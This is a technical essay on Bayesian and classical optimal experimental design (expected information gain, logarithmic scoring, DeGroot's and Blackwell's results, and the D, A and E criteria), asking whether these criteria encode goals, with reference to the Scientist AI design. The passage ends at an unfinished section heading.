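# Whether value of information and optimal experimental design build goals into the choice of experiments

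## How an experiment is scored by what it is expected to teach

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by calculation. Before collecting any data, the experimenter writes down their beliefs as probabilities, works out what each available experiment might show, and picks the one with the best expected result, which usually means the one expected to be most informative. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists applications in psychology, physics, neuroscience and machine learning, among other fields. In the adaptive version, a computer can run the whole cycle, using the results so far to choose each new experiment.

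Somebody has to choose the score that ranks experiments by how much they will teach. The rule of running whichever experiment will teach most seems to leave purposes out, but the choice of score raises the question of whether a machine following that rule has been given a goal.

The design of an experiment, d, is the part the experimenter controls, including what they measure, on what, how often, and under which conditions. The outcome, y, is the resulting data. Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe a study in which horses received a dose of the drug theophylline. The design was a set of 18 times at which to draw blood, and the outcome was the drug concentration at each time. The target quantity, θ, is the unknown that the experimenter wants to learn about. In the horse study, it could be the area under the concentration curve, the time at which the concentration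 peaks, or the height of the peak.

Three probability distributions connect these. The prior, p(θ), holds the experimenter's beliefs about the target before the experiment. The likelihood, p(y | θ, d), gives the probability of each outcome if the target has a particular value. The posterior, p(θ | y, d), holds the beliefs after the outcome is in, and Bayes' rule computes it:

p(θ | y, d) = p(y | θ, d) × p(θ) / p(y | d)

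The denominator is the overall probability of the outcome, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Suppose the answer to a yes/no question has a 50% prior probability of being "yes", and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no. If the test comes back "yes", the posterior probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 90%.

To rank designs, the experimenter also needs a utility function, which assigns a number to how good a result is by someone's lights. Write u(d, y, θ) for the value of having run design d and seen outcome y when the truth is θ. Nobody knows y or θ in advance, so the score of a design is the average over both:

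U(d) = Σ p(y, θ | d) × u(d, y, θ), summed over all outcomes and all values of the target

For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. This expected utility is the general formula of the field, but it does not specify u, which can measure accuracy, money, or the number of patients who recover. Chaloner and Verdinelli advise choosing a utility that reflects the purpose of the experiment, and note that the best design for estimating a parameter need not be the best one for predicting future data.

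### Expected information gain

The best-known way to score an experiment by what it is expected to teach uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Entropy, in bits, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each answer. A yes/no question at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question with eight equally likely answers has 3 bits. A yes/no question at 90% has 0.469 bits, and a question whose answer is certain has 0 bits.

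If u is the fall in entropy from prior to posterior, the general formula gives the expected information gain (EIG):

EIG(d) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, d)

Here H stands for entropy. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, show that the same number equals the mutual information between target and outcome, which one can compute from the other side:

EIG(d) = H(y | d) − H(y | θ, d)

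EIG can also be written as the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the target. This form shows why EIG does not reward noise. A fair coin toss is as unpredictable as a yes/no outcome can be, but knowing the target would not help anyone predict it, so the two terms cancel and the toss scores zero.

EIG is never negative on average, but a single result can leave the experimenter less sure than before. If "yes" starts at 90%, the same 90%-reliable test has an 18% chance of coming back "no". That result lowers the probability of "yes" to 50% and raises entropy from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. The more likely result, "yes", raises the probability to nearly 99%. On average the test gains about 0.211 bits, compared with 0.531 bits on a question that starts at 50%. How much an experiment is expected to teach therefore depends on the experimenter's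 prior.

EIG is attractive as a neutral measure because it does not depend on the units or labels of the target. Huan and colleagues note that any one-to-one relabelling of θ leaves EIG unchanged, so experiments about a temperature rank the same whether it is expressed in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A score that adds up the variances of several parameters lacks this property, because changing the units of one parameter changes its weight in the sum.

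### Two questions and two experiments

An example shows what EIG can and cannot determine. Two independent yes/no questions, A and B, each have a 50% chance of being yes, so together they carry 2 bits of entropy. We can run only one of two experiments. Experiment 1 answers B with certainty and gives no information about A. Experiment 2 answers A correctly 90% of the time and gives no information about B.

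After experiment 1, B has no entropy left and A still has its 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. After experiment 2, B still has its 1 bit and A has 0.469 bits, whatever the test result, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. With both questions as the target, experiment 1 has nearly twice the EIG of experiment 2.

Now let A be whether a village well is contaminated, and B whether a coin in a sealed box lies heads up. EIG is higher for opening the box, because that removes more uncertainty about the pair. Most people would say the target should include only A, in which case experiment 2 scores 0.531 bits and opening the box scores zero. But the reason to exclude the coin is that people drink from the well, which the formula for EIG does not take into account.

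Some experiments can be ranked with hardly any choice about how to measure information. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians disagree about what counts as a valid measure and sets out minimal requirements. In Huan and colleagues' summary, the measure must be a real number, be zero when the outcome is independent of the unknowns, and respect an ordering called sufficiency. Under this ordering, if adding random noise to one experiment's data, without knowing the truth, would reproduce the data of another, the noisier experiment may not score higher. For example, reversing a random tenth of the results of a perfect test of the well turns it into the 90% test, so every valid measure ranks the perfect test at least as high.

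Experiments 1 and 2 are not related in this way, because no amount of added noise turns a look inside the box into a test of the well, or the reverse. The minimal requirements do not rank the two, since information about A alone satisfies them as well as information about A and B together does. So the case for neutrality is good where one experiment contains the other, but it does not extend to the more usual situation, where a budget forces a choice between different things to learn.

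### Knowledge and decisions

The two traditions behind the modern theory chose different utilities. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) brought Shannon's measure of information into the design of experiments for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) started from a person who has to act and can pay for information first. Lindley then followed Raiffa and Schlaifer, as Chaloner and Verdinelli recount, and in 1972 presented experimental design as a decision problem with a general utility, so information gain became one utility among several.

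In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example, a decision-maker must accept or reject a lot of 1,000 manufactured items without knowing how many are defective, but may inspect any number of them first. The utility depends on how many items they inspect, how many defects they find, what they decide, and how many items in the lot are defective. If inspection destroys items, the cost of the sample includes the cost of making the good items destroyed. To value a sample size, the decision-maker finds the best decision after each possible result and averages the resulting utilities. The improvement over deciding without the sample is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). If no possible result would change the decision, the sample is worth nothing by this measure, even if it gives a lot of information about the number of defects.

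An epistemic goal is a preference about the state of someone's beliefs, such as being less uncertain about A. A practical goal is a preference about the state of the world apart from anyone's beliefs about it, such as clean water in the well or few defective items in the shop. Lindley's 1956 criterion expresses an epistemic goal, while the inspector of the lot has a practical one.

Scientists have a reasonable motive for scoring experiments by expected information gain (EIG). Loredo, in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, remarks that costs and benefits are obvious in fields such as econometrics, while physical scientists mostly want to report what the data imply for various hypotheses. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, likewise starts from the fact that a scientist typically has no clear idea of the utility of the results, then proves that maximizing expected information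 is a special case of maximizing expected utility. An astronomer measuring the orbit of a distant planet would struggle to say what the answer is worth, but can use EIG to choose observations without doing so.

Lindley (1977) gives a deeper defence in *The distinction between inference and decision*. He argues that the posterior can stand without any decision, yet contains everything in the data that is relevant to any decision the data can inform. On this view, the scientist who works on the posterior serves every later user without favouring any of them. This is a sound argument for reporting the posterior from data already in hand and letting others act on it, but it is a weaker guide to which data to collect. The villagers who need to know about the well can use a posterior, but the one from experiment 1 leaves them no better informed about the well. Entropy gives equal value to a bit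 about the coin and a bit about the well, even though users of the results may value them differently.

### Three claims about goals

People who say that a criterion such as EIG "smuggles in goals" may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim, that the criterion encodes a preference, is true, and specialists say so. Huan and colleagues, for example, describe design criteria as ways to "encode the goal of performing an experiment". Ranking experiments by EIG means preferring those that leave less expected entropy in a chosen target, and the comparison of the well with the coin shows that this preference determines the choice in real cases.

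The preference expressed by EIG alone is epistemic, not practical. The score depends only on probabilities, so swapping the labels "clean" and "contaminated", along with their probabilities, leaves it unchanged. An experiment doesn't score higher for being likely to bring good news or for making the water cleaner. A practical goal can still influence the choice of target, as when a health officer chooses A because people drink from the well. That goal is the officer's, and it affects the calculation only through the choice of A.

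The strongest claim is that a system using the criterion becomes goal-directed, which no formula can settle by itself. A spreadsheet that prints the EIG of ten designs for a person to read does not act on the ranking. Loredo's scheme goes further by repeating a cycle of observation, inference and design, in which each design determines the next observation. He says explicitly that choosing the experiment is a decision problem and goes beyond inference. A machine that ran this cycle unaided would select actions by their predicted effects, even if only the effects on its own later beliefs. Whether that makes it an agent depends on what else agency requires.

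A practical goal can shape the choice of experiment without any machine pursuing anything, as when Raiffa and Schlaifer's inspector does the calculations by hand. A machine could also pursue information persistently, by whatever means it found, with no practical goal in its utility. An epistemic goal in the criterion therefore doesn't prove that a system built on it is harmless.

### Where a goal could enter

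EIG is only one component of a procedure for choosing experiments, and a goal could enter through any of the others as well:

- The score has rivals. EIG measures uncertainty with a logarithm, and someone has to justify the logarithm. The classical letter-named criteria compress uncertainty about many parameters into one number in different ways: A-optimality minimizes the average variance of the estimates, while E-optimality minimizes the variance of the worst-estimated combination.
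- Someone writes down the possible answers and picks the target among them. Huan and colleagues show the effect with a single sensor that measures a drifting substance. The best place for the sensor when the target is the source of the substance is markedly different from the best place when the target is a future concentration at a given spot.
- Costs, limits and decisions bring in money, risk and the interests of whoever will act on the result. Loredo notes that one can subtract the cost of an experiment from its utility, but to subtract dollars from bits somebody has to set an exchange rate.
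- The selection rule turns scores into a choice. A system can always run the top-scoring experiment, or it can draw experiments at random, with better ones more likely to come up.
- The planning horizon fixes how far ahead the score looks. A greedy design takes the best next experiment, whereas a longer plan may accept a dull one because it makes a later one more informative.
- In a working laboratory system, people also decide which experiments are on the menu, what the software may do without asking, and when it stops.
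- The system itself may or may not count as an agent. This bears directly on the Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that estimates probabilities about the world without pursuing goals, if such a system is also to choose experiments.

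## Information gain as expected utility under the logarithmic score

Entropy is one of many measures of uncertainty, so anyone who ranks experiments by EIG needs a reason for using the logarithm. The usual reason, from decision theory, is that EIG equals the value of an experiment to someone whose only task is to report probabilities and whose score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. How neutral this makes EIG depends on why an inquirer should accept this task and scoring rule.

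### Lindley's measure

Lindley reversed the sign of Shannon's entropy to measure the information in a distribution as Σ p log₂ p. The expected information gain (EIG) is the average increase in this measure from prior to posterior.

Given a 50% probability that the village well is contaminated, one run of the 90%-accurate test provides 0.531 bits, and a second, independent run adds 0.211 bits. The total of 0.742 bits is the same as the formula gives when both results are treated as one experiment.

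### From the logarithmic score to EIG

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability distribution based on which answer turns out to be true. It is proper if stating one's real beliefs maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a lower expected score. The logarithmic score is log₂ q(θ), where q(θ) is the stated probability of the true answer θ. The score is 0 if that probability was 100%, −1 if it was 50%, and about −3.3 if it was 10%.

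Bernardo imagines a scientist who runs design d, sees outcome y, and must then report a distribution q for the target. The derivation takes four steps:

1. After seeing y, the scientist believes p(θ | y, d), so a report q has an expected payment of Σ p(θ | y, d) × log₂ q(θ).
2. Honesty is the best policy. Reporting q instead of the real posterior p costs Σ p × log₂(p/q) on average, a quantity called the relative entropy, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.
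3. The best expected payment after y is therefore Σ p × log₂ p, with p the posterior. This is −H(θ | y, d). Without the experiment, the best expected payment is −H(θ).
4. Averaging over the outcomes and subtracting gives H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, d), which is EIG(d).

In the well example, an honest report has an expected score of −1 bit before the test and 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.469 bits after it. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the test's expected information gain.

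Bernardo also proved something in the other direction. Suppose the utility of a report is strictly proper, smooth, and local, meaning that it depends on the report only through the probability given to the true answer. Then it must have the form

u(q, θ) = A × log q(θ) + B(θ)

where A is a constant and B is any function of the truth. The gain from an experiment becomes A × EIG, so all such utilities rank designs in the same order. The constant only sets a price: *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone who earns b times the logarithmic score is in effect selling information at b per unit.

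The function B matters more for the question of goals, because it would represent any preference the scientist has about the world. Suppose the scientist receives a bonus of 5 if the well is clean, whatever the report. Before the test, the bonus is worth 5 times the prior probability of "clean". After the test, it is worth 5 times the posterior probability, which on average equals the prior. The bonus therefore cancels when designs are compared, so a scientist who wants the well to be clean will choose the same test as one who wants it to be contaminated.

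The bonus cancels only if the prior does not depend on the design. Huan and colleagues assume this throughout their review, and it holds for an experiment that only observes. If the test requires a borehole that might let sewage into the well, the probability of "clean" depends on whether anyone drills, and the bonus no longer cancels. A scientist with that stake would take the bonus into account, although EIG would still leave it out.

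### Other measures of uncertainty and the decisions behind them

The logarithmic score is one case of a general construction. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) allowed any non-negative function of a distribution to measure its uncertainty, and defined the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in uncertainty. He remarked that the choice of function would typically depend on how the experimenter means to use the knowledge.

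The uncertainty function should be concave, meaning that the uncertainty of an average of two distributions is at least the average of their uncertainties. Since the possible posteriors average to the prior, an experiment then never raises uncertainty on average.

In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot shows how a decision problem produces such a function. Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best decision for someone with beliefs p. For a yes/no question, the expected utility of any fixed decision is a straight line when plotted against the probability of "yes". V is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex and −V is concave. The expected rise in V from an experiment is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Conversely, every suitably regular concave function arises in this way from some decision problem.

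Three decision problems give three familiar measures:

| What the inquirer does | What the inquirer earns | Uncertainty that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports a distribution | The logarithm of the probability given to the truth | Entropy |
| Estimates a number | Minus the squared error | Variance |
| Guesses the answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Chance that the best guess is wrong |

If the answer to a yes/no question is coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", estimating that number amounts to reporting the probability of "yes". The squared error is then called the quadratic score.

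Some statisticians had distinguished measures of information that use a utility function from those that use only probabilities. DeGroot denied that the distinction is sharp, because choosing the curve V is "tantamount to the choice of a utility function" in some decision problem. This bears directly on the claim of neutrality, because entropy, variance and the chance of a wrong guess all seem to depend only on the probabilities, yet each corresponds to a different decision problem.

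In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news in some decision problem. They prove that the valid measures are exactly those with three properties, two of which are that news that leaves beliefs unchanged carries no information and that the order of the news does not change the total information on average. Every concave function that is zero at certainty is a valid measure of uncertainty. According to *Dual Scoring*, which generalizes a result by Grünwald and Dawid (2004), each proper scoring rule corresponds to its own strictly convex function of the probabilities, and the logarithmic score corresponds to the entropy function.

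In *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations*, Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie (2019) apply Bernardo's argument to other scores. For any strictly proper score, maximizing the expected score gives the same best designs as maximizing the expected reduction in that score's entropy. Using Hyvärinen's score instead of the logarithmic score, for example, gives a criterion called Fisher information gain. Bernardo's framework therefore justifies a family of criteria, and only the further condition of locality singles out EIG.

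### What counts as information in a single result

DeGroot's treatment of single results suggests that EIG need not be read as a preference for certainty, even though it is higher when entropy is expected to fall further. He argues that no data carry negative information, not even a result that leaves someone less sure, because such a result indicates that the prior was in the wrong place. He therefore compares the best decision after the result with the decision the person would otherwise have made, and judges both by their expected utility under the new beliefs. The difference is never negative, and under the logarithmic score it equals the relative entropy from the old beliefs to the new.

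If the villagers are 90% sure that the well is contaminated and the 90%-accurate test comes back "clean", entropy rises by 0.531 bits. On DeGroot's measure, that result provides 0.737 bits of information, while the expected result, "contaminated", provides only 0.096. Weighted by their probabilities of 18% and 82%, the two average 0.211 bits, which is exactly the EIG. An inquirer who values certainty would therefore rank designs the same way as one who values having their beliefs corrected.

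### Two tests of the same well

The ranking in the earlier comparison of the well with the coin depended on the choice of target. Even with the target fixed, the ranking can depend on the score. Suppose the prior probability of contamination is 50%, and the choice is between the 90% test and a test that reveals the truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives no information.

After the 90% test, the villagers are 90% sure whatever the result. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, variance from 0.25 to 0.09, and the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The revealing test removes all the uncertainty 60% of the time and none otherwise, so on average it removes 60% by any of the three measures.

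| Score | 90% test | Truth revealed with probability 0.6 | Probability of revealing at which the tests tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bits of EIG | 0.531 | 0.600 | 0.531 |
| Fall in variance | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Gain in chance of a correct guess | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The revealing test has the higher EIG, but the 90% test does better under the other two scores. The rankings differ because a remaining 10% doubt counts differently under each score. It amounts to 47% of the original entropy, 36% of the original variance, and 20% of the original chance of guessing wrong. Removing the last doubts is therefore worth most under the logarithmic score, which is why a test that sometimes removes them completely ranks higher under it.

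The disagreement also depends on the prior. If the villagers start 90% sure that the well is contaminated, the revealing test does better than the 90% test on all three scores. It gains 0.281 bits against 0.211, reduces variance by 0.054 against 0.035, and raises the probability of a correct guess by 0.06 against zero. The 90% test does not improve the guess because even a surprising result only lowers the probability of contamination to 50%, where the original guess is still as good as the alternative.

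The revealing test has the higher EIG at every prior short of certainty. Lindley used his measure to compare some pairs of experiments without reference to a prior. For this pair, such a comparison removes any dependence on what the inquirer believes, but someone who only has to guess still has good reason to choose the other test at a prior of 50%.

There are other possibilities besides the three scores. Suppose the villagers must close the well or leave it open, and that drinking contaminated water is 100 times as bad as closing a clean well. Starting from a 50% chance of contamination, they would close it. If the result of the 90% test is "clean", a 10% chance of contamination remains, which is still enough reason to close the well. The 90% test can't change what they do, so its EVSI is zero. The revealing test has a 30% chance of showing that the well is clean and letting them keep it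 open. It would be the better test for them even if it revealed the truth only one time in a hundred.

### Where all decision-makers agree

David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one experiment is better than another for everybody. This is the sufficiency ordering on which Ginebra built his minimal requirements. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture in economics, sets out three equivalent conditions:

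- Every decision-maker does at least as well with the first experiment as with the second, whatever the available actions and their utilities.
- Someone with the result of the first experiment can generate a result of the second by randomizing, without knowing the truth.
- The first experiment lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the second for every concave measure of uncertainty.

If the revealing test works with probability 0.8, someone with its result can imitate the 90% test by repeating the answer when there is one and tossing a fair coin when there isn't. The imitation is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, whether or not the well is contaminated. They can therefore do anything with the revealing test that they could do with the 90% test, by discarding some of the information in its result. If the revealing test works with probability above 0.8, they would have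 to add a little more noise to bring the imitation down to 90%.

Below 0.8, neither test dominates. The guesser who starts at 50% does better with the 90% test, and the cautious villagers do better with the revealing test. Adding noise cannot turn a test that never gives certainty into one that sometimes does.

The agreement concerns averages. A test that reveals the truth with probability 0.8 has a 20% chance of giving no information, whereas the 90% test always shifts the villagers' beliefs from 50%. DeGroot gives an example with the same structure, in which the better experiment gives no information two times out of three and the worse one always gives some. He adds that the experimenter has to look at the whole distribution of possible information when the overall utility is not simply the utility of the decision minus a linear cost. For example, a laboratory that needs some result by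 the end of its grant might reasonably pick the dominated 90% test.

With that qualification, Blackwell's order is the part of the ranking that needs no choice of score, but it still needs a target and leaves most pairs of experiments unranked. Ginebra says that information in an experiment has many dimensions, and that ranking all experiments requires a measure that captures "the one aspect" one cares about most. So the reversal between the two tests reflects a difference in what people care about, which the evidence and the prior do not settle, rather than an error in one of the scores.

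### The case for the logarithm

Defenders of EIG can accept all this and still deny that the choice of the logarithm is just a matter of taste. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* argues that the logarithmic score is the clear favourite among proper scores and probably the only serious contender. The argument rests on a uniqueness theorem by Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), which has a short proof.

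Suppose a question has three or more possible answers, and the payment is f(x), where x is the probability that the report gave to the true answer. With three answers, an inquirer with beliefs p₁, p₂, p₃ chooses reported probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, which must add to 1, to maximize p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃). At the best report, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so p₁f′(q₁) = p₂f′(q₂) = p₃f′(q₃), where f′ is the slope of f. Properness requires the best report to be the honest one, so p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) for all possible beliefs. Then x × f′(x) must be constant, so f must be a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant. McCutcheon shows that the theorem holds even without assuming that f is smooth.

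The theorem does not apply to the two tests of the well, because the question they address has only two answers. With two answers, the probability given to the true one fixes the probability given to the other, so every score is local. The condition on f weakens to xf′(x) = (1 − x)f′(1 − x), which the quadratic score also meets. A defender of the logarithmic score can reply that an inquirer should use one rule for all questions, and that questions with three answers determine which rule that is. This demand for a single rule is sensible, but it does not follow from the two-answer case.

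McCutcheon's best argument for locality is an example in which someone tosses a coin of uncertain bias and, if it lands tails, rolls a die of uncertain bias. The possible answers are "heads", "tails and six", and "tails and not six". Amy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, while Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Amy and Beatrice tie under the logarithmic score, but Amy counts as less accurate under the quadratic score, even though they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die.

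The philosopher James Joyce had defended an opposing principle, that when two different reports are equally accurate, the report midway between them should be more accurate than either. Beatrice's report is midway between Amy's and its mirror image (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the principle favours Beatrice's. Joyce's reason was that randomly disturbing a person's beliefs should make them less accurate. McCutcheon answers that shifting probability between two false answers moves a person neither towards the truth nor away from it, and notes that Joyce later treated the principle as optional.

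McCutcheon has the stronger argument when the answers are mere labels. But when the answers are quantities, many inquirers care how far off they were, and locality ignores this. Suppose the contamination of the well is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 units. Test P tells the villagers whether it is 0, and test Q tells them whether it is 1. Both have an EIG of 0.918 bits. Yet someone who must choose a dose of disinfectant, and whose loss is the square of the error, gains nothing from Q, because the best dose is 1 unit whatever the result, just as it is without a test. P reduces the expected squared error from 0.67 to 0.17. Adopting locality means treating near misses and wild misses alike, which is the wrong preference for someone choosing a dose.

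**Strict properness.** Properness alone is a very weak assumption, because any decision problem yields a proper score if each report is scored by the utility of the decision it would recommend. Strict properness also requires every change in belief to be worth something, even a change that alters no decision. For example, the 90% test is useless to the guesser who starts 90% sure, but its EIG is 0.211 bits. People who value knowledge for its own sake will agree with this requirement, as will scientists who publish for readers with unknown purposes. It is still a view about what is worth having, and Raiffa and Schlaifer's inspector does not share it.

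**Additivity.** DeGroot proves that, for every measure of his kind, the expected information from two successive experiments adds up to the expected information from both together. Some statisticians had thought this property distinguished Lindley's measure from others, and DeGroot cites Lindley's 1956 paper as one place where the claim appears. The rise in V from the prior to the first posterior plus the rise from the first posterior to the second equals the total rise, because the middle term cancels. For two runs of the 90% test on the well, the expected variance falls by 0.160 and then by 0.035, for a total of 0.195. The probability of a correct guess rises by 0.40 and then by zero, for a total of 0.40.

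Entropy also has a rarer kind of additivity, over questions, because the entropy of a pair of questions equals the entropy of one plus the average entropy of the other once the first is answered. With two independent yes/no questions at 50%, each answer is worth 1 bit, in either order. The quadratic score, applied to the four combined answers, gives an uncertainty of 0.75 at the start, 0.5 after one answer and 0 after both, so the second answer is worth twice as much as the first. Scoring each question separately makes the two answers equally valuable, but then the scientist has to say what counts as a separate question. The logarithmic score doesn't require that choice, which is a real advantage in a large model where the division into questions is arbitrary. Its drawback is that a bit has the same value whichever question it answers, so a bit about the coin in the sealed box counts as much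 as a bit about the well.

In 1998 Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, and that it reacts too strongly to differences between tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. McCutcheon replies that a forecaster who gives an event a one-in-a-trillion chance loses only about 40 bits if it happens, and that someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens would lose bets on it without limit. The infinite penalty matters less in choosing experiments than in judging forecasts, since the inquirer averages over their own beliefs and an answer with zero probability adds nothing to the average. Sensitivity to small doubts does affect the choice, as the two tests of the well show.

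### An "as if" utility

The remaining defence is that the utility behind the logarithmic score attaches to reports rather than to the state of the world. Paying the astronomer by the logarithm of a reported probability is only a hypothetical device for ordering designs. Bernardo likewise presents his result as a way to choose experiments for scientists who cannot say what their results are worth. On this view, saying that EIG maximizes utility means only that it ranks designs consistently by how well they inform.

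The cancellation of B supports a good part of this defence, because under the theorem's assumptions an inquirer's stake in which answer is true makes no difference to the ranking. But using the ranking does not show that a person has only an epistemic goal. Suppose a gambler has to divide a sum of money among the possible answers, at odds fixed in advance, and values each doubling of wealth equally. If the gambler puts a share q(θ) on each answer θ, the utility when θ is true is log₂ q(θ) plus a term for the odds, which is exactly Bernardo's form. The best division matches the gambler's probabilities, and an experiment is worth its EIG, measured in doublings of wealth. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2013) find the same quantity in the market for information. They use the buyer's preferences to derive an index of how appealing a purchase of information is, and this index depends on the relative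 entropy from prior to posterior.

The gambler wants money and the astronomer wants to know about a planet, but with the same prior and the same available experiments they would make the same choice. So someone who chooses experiments by EIG may or may not have a practical goal. Whether anything that acts on such a utility counts as an agent is a separate question, outside the theorem's scope. The theorem does show that by using the logarithm, the astronomer commits to valuing every refinement of belief, giving no more credit for a near miss than for any other miss, and assigning a bit of information the same value whichever hypotheses it concerns.

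## Classical optimality criteria and the losses they imply

Classical design theory, developed in the mid-twentieth century, ranks experiments without a prior or a scoring rule. It describes each design by a matrix and reduces the matrix to one number. The statistician Jack Kiefer began the practice of naming these reductions by letter in 1958. Most of them are the right choice for someone with a particular loss, which is a penalty for error, or a utility with its sign reversed.

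### The information matrix

In a linear model, each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknown parameters plus noise:

y = f₁(x)θ₁ + … + f_p(x)θ_p + noise

The experimenter chooses the setting x, and f(x) is the list of known weights at that setting. For a straight line, the weights are 1 and x, θ₁ is the intercept, and θ₂ is the slope. The information matrix F is the sum of f(x)f(x)ᵀ/σ² over all measurements, where σ is the noise standard deviation of each measurement. Each term is a square table of the products of the weights, divided by the noise variance.

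The inverse, F⁻¹, is the covariance matrix of the usual least-squares estimates, with their variances on the diagonal. In a linear model F does not depend on the true parameters, so the experimenter can compute it before taking any data. In a nonlinear model it does, so experimenters either evaluate it at a best guess of the parameters or average over a prior.

Suppose a laboratory can make 30 measurements, divided between nitrate in one well and fluoride in another. The parameters are the two true concentrations in milligrams per litre, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for nitrate and 2 for fluoride. With n₁ measurements of nitrate and n₂ of fluoride, F is diagonal with entries n₁ and n₂/4, so the estimates have variances 1/n₁ and 4/n₂. More measurements of one well leave fewer for the other, so no split minimizes both variances.

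### Five criteria and five splits

| Criterion | What the best design minimizes | Loss | Nitrate/fluoride split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | det F⁻¹, which measures the volume of the joint confidence region | Information lost about all parameters jointly | 15/15 |
| A | tr F⁻¹, the sum of the variances | Summed squared error | 10/20 |
| E | The largest eigenvalue of F⁻¹, which is the variance in the worst-estimated direction | Squared error in the worst direction | 6/24 |
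| c | cᵀF⁻¹c, the variance of one chosen combination | Squared error in that combination | 30/0 for nitrate alone |
| I | The average of f(x)ᵀF⁻¹f(x) over a chosen region | Average squared error of predictions | 10/20 if both wells count equally |

In this example the determinant is the product of the two variances, 4/(n₁n₂), which is smallest when n₁ and n₂ are equal. A-optimality minimizes the sum of the variances, which falls from 0.333 at 15/15 to 0.300 at 10/20 because extra measurements reduce the variance more for the noisier quantity. E-optimality minimizes the larger variance, which makes the two equal at 1/6 each. The c-optimal design for nitrate gives the lowest variance for that estimate, 1/30, but provides no information about fluoride.

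The A, c and I criteria all correspond to the loss (θ − θ̂)ᵀB(θ − θ̂), where θ̂ is the estimate and B is a matrix of weights. Chaloner and Verdinelli derive A and c from this loss. For plain A-optimality, B weights all squared errors equally. For c-optimality, B is ccᵀ, and for I-optimality it is the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over the region. Someone has to choose B, and the choice can change the design. For instance, if four-fifths of the predictions that matter concern nitrate, the I-optimal split moves from 10/20 to 15/15.

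Chaloner and Verdinelli also discuss a trial that compares several new treatments with a control. When little is known beforehand, the A-optimal design for the differences from the control gives the control √k times as many observations as each of the k new treatments. With four new treatments and 30 observations, the control gets 10 and each new treatment gets 5, whereas D-optimality gives all five groups 6 each. Every comparison includes the control, so an error in its estimated mean adds more to the A-type loss than the same error for one new treatment.

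D-optimality doesn't measure the shape of the confidence region. Splits of 10/20 and 20/10 have the same determinant, but the sum of the variances is 0.30 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Karl (2026), in *Factoring A-Optimality into D-Optimality and Sphericity*, shows that when both criteria are written so that higher is better, A equals D multiplied by an index of how close the region is to a sphere. The index is 0.94 for 10/20 and 0.63 for 20/10. In one family of seven-run designs with the same D value, Karl finds that the two designs with equal variances for every coefficient have the worst A values. The sphericity index also depends on how strongly the estimates are correlated, so equal variances don't guarantee a good A value.

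### Criteria with several losses, or none

Different losses can lead to the same optimality criterion. Chaloner and Verdinelli list three utilities that lead to D-optimality in the linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. They are Shannon information, a quadratic scoring rule for the reported density, and a penalty of 1 unless the estimate falls within a tiny distance of the truth. The third leads to D-optimality because the chance of being that close is proportional to the height of the posterior at its peak, and a Gaussian peak is highest when the determinant of its covariance is smallest. So a D-optimal design would suit both someone who wants to know everything about the parameters and someone who only cares about getting an almost exact estimate.

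According to Chaloner and Verdinelli, E-optimality does not appear to correspond to any utility function. They motivate it by supposing that the experimenter doesn't know which combination of parameters will matter, and so guards against the one that would be estimated least precisely.

A small example shows why the worst-direction measure is hard to derive from an ordinary utility. Suppose a leak lies one unit north, south, east or west of the well, with equal probability. The variance of its position is 0.5 in every direction. If someone correctly reports that it lies on the north–south line, the east–west variance drops to zero, but the north–south variance rises to 1. Learning that it lies on the east–west line would also raise the largest variance to 1, so free and accurate news about which line the leak is on is certain to make the worst-direction measure worse. That can't happen with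 a measure derived from a decision problem, because a decision-maker could always ignore the news.

E-optimality can still be reasonable. For example, a laboratory that serves many clients with different questions may refuse to leave any of them with a very poor estimate. But this is a policy about the worst case, and an average over outcomes doesn't express it.

### Where D-optimality and information gain agree

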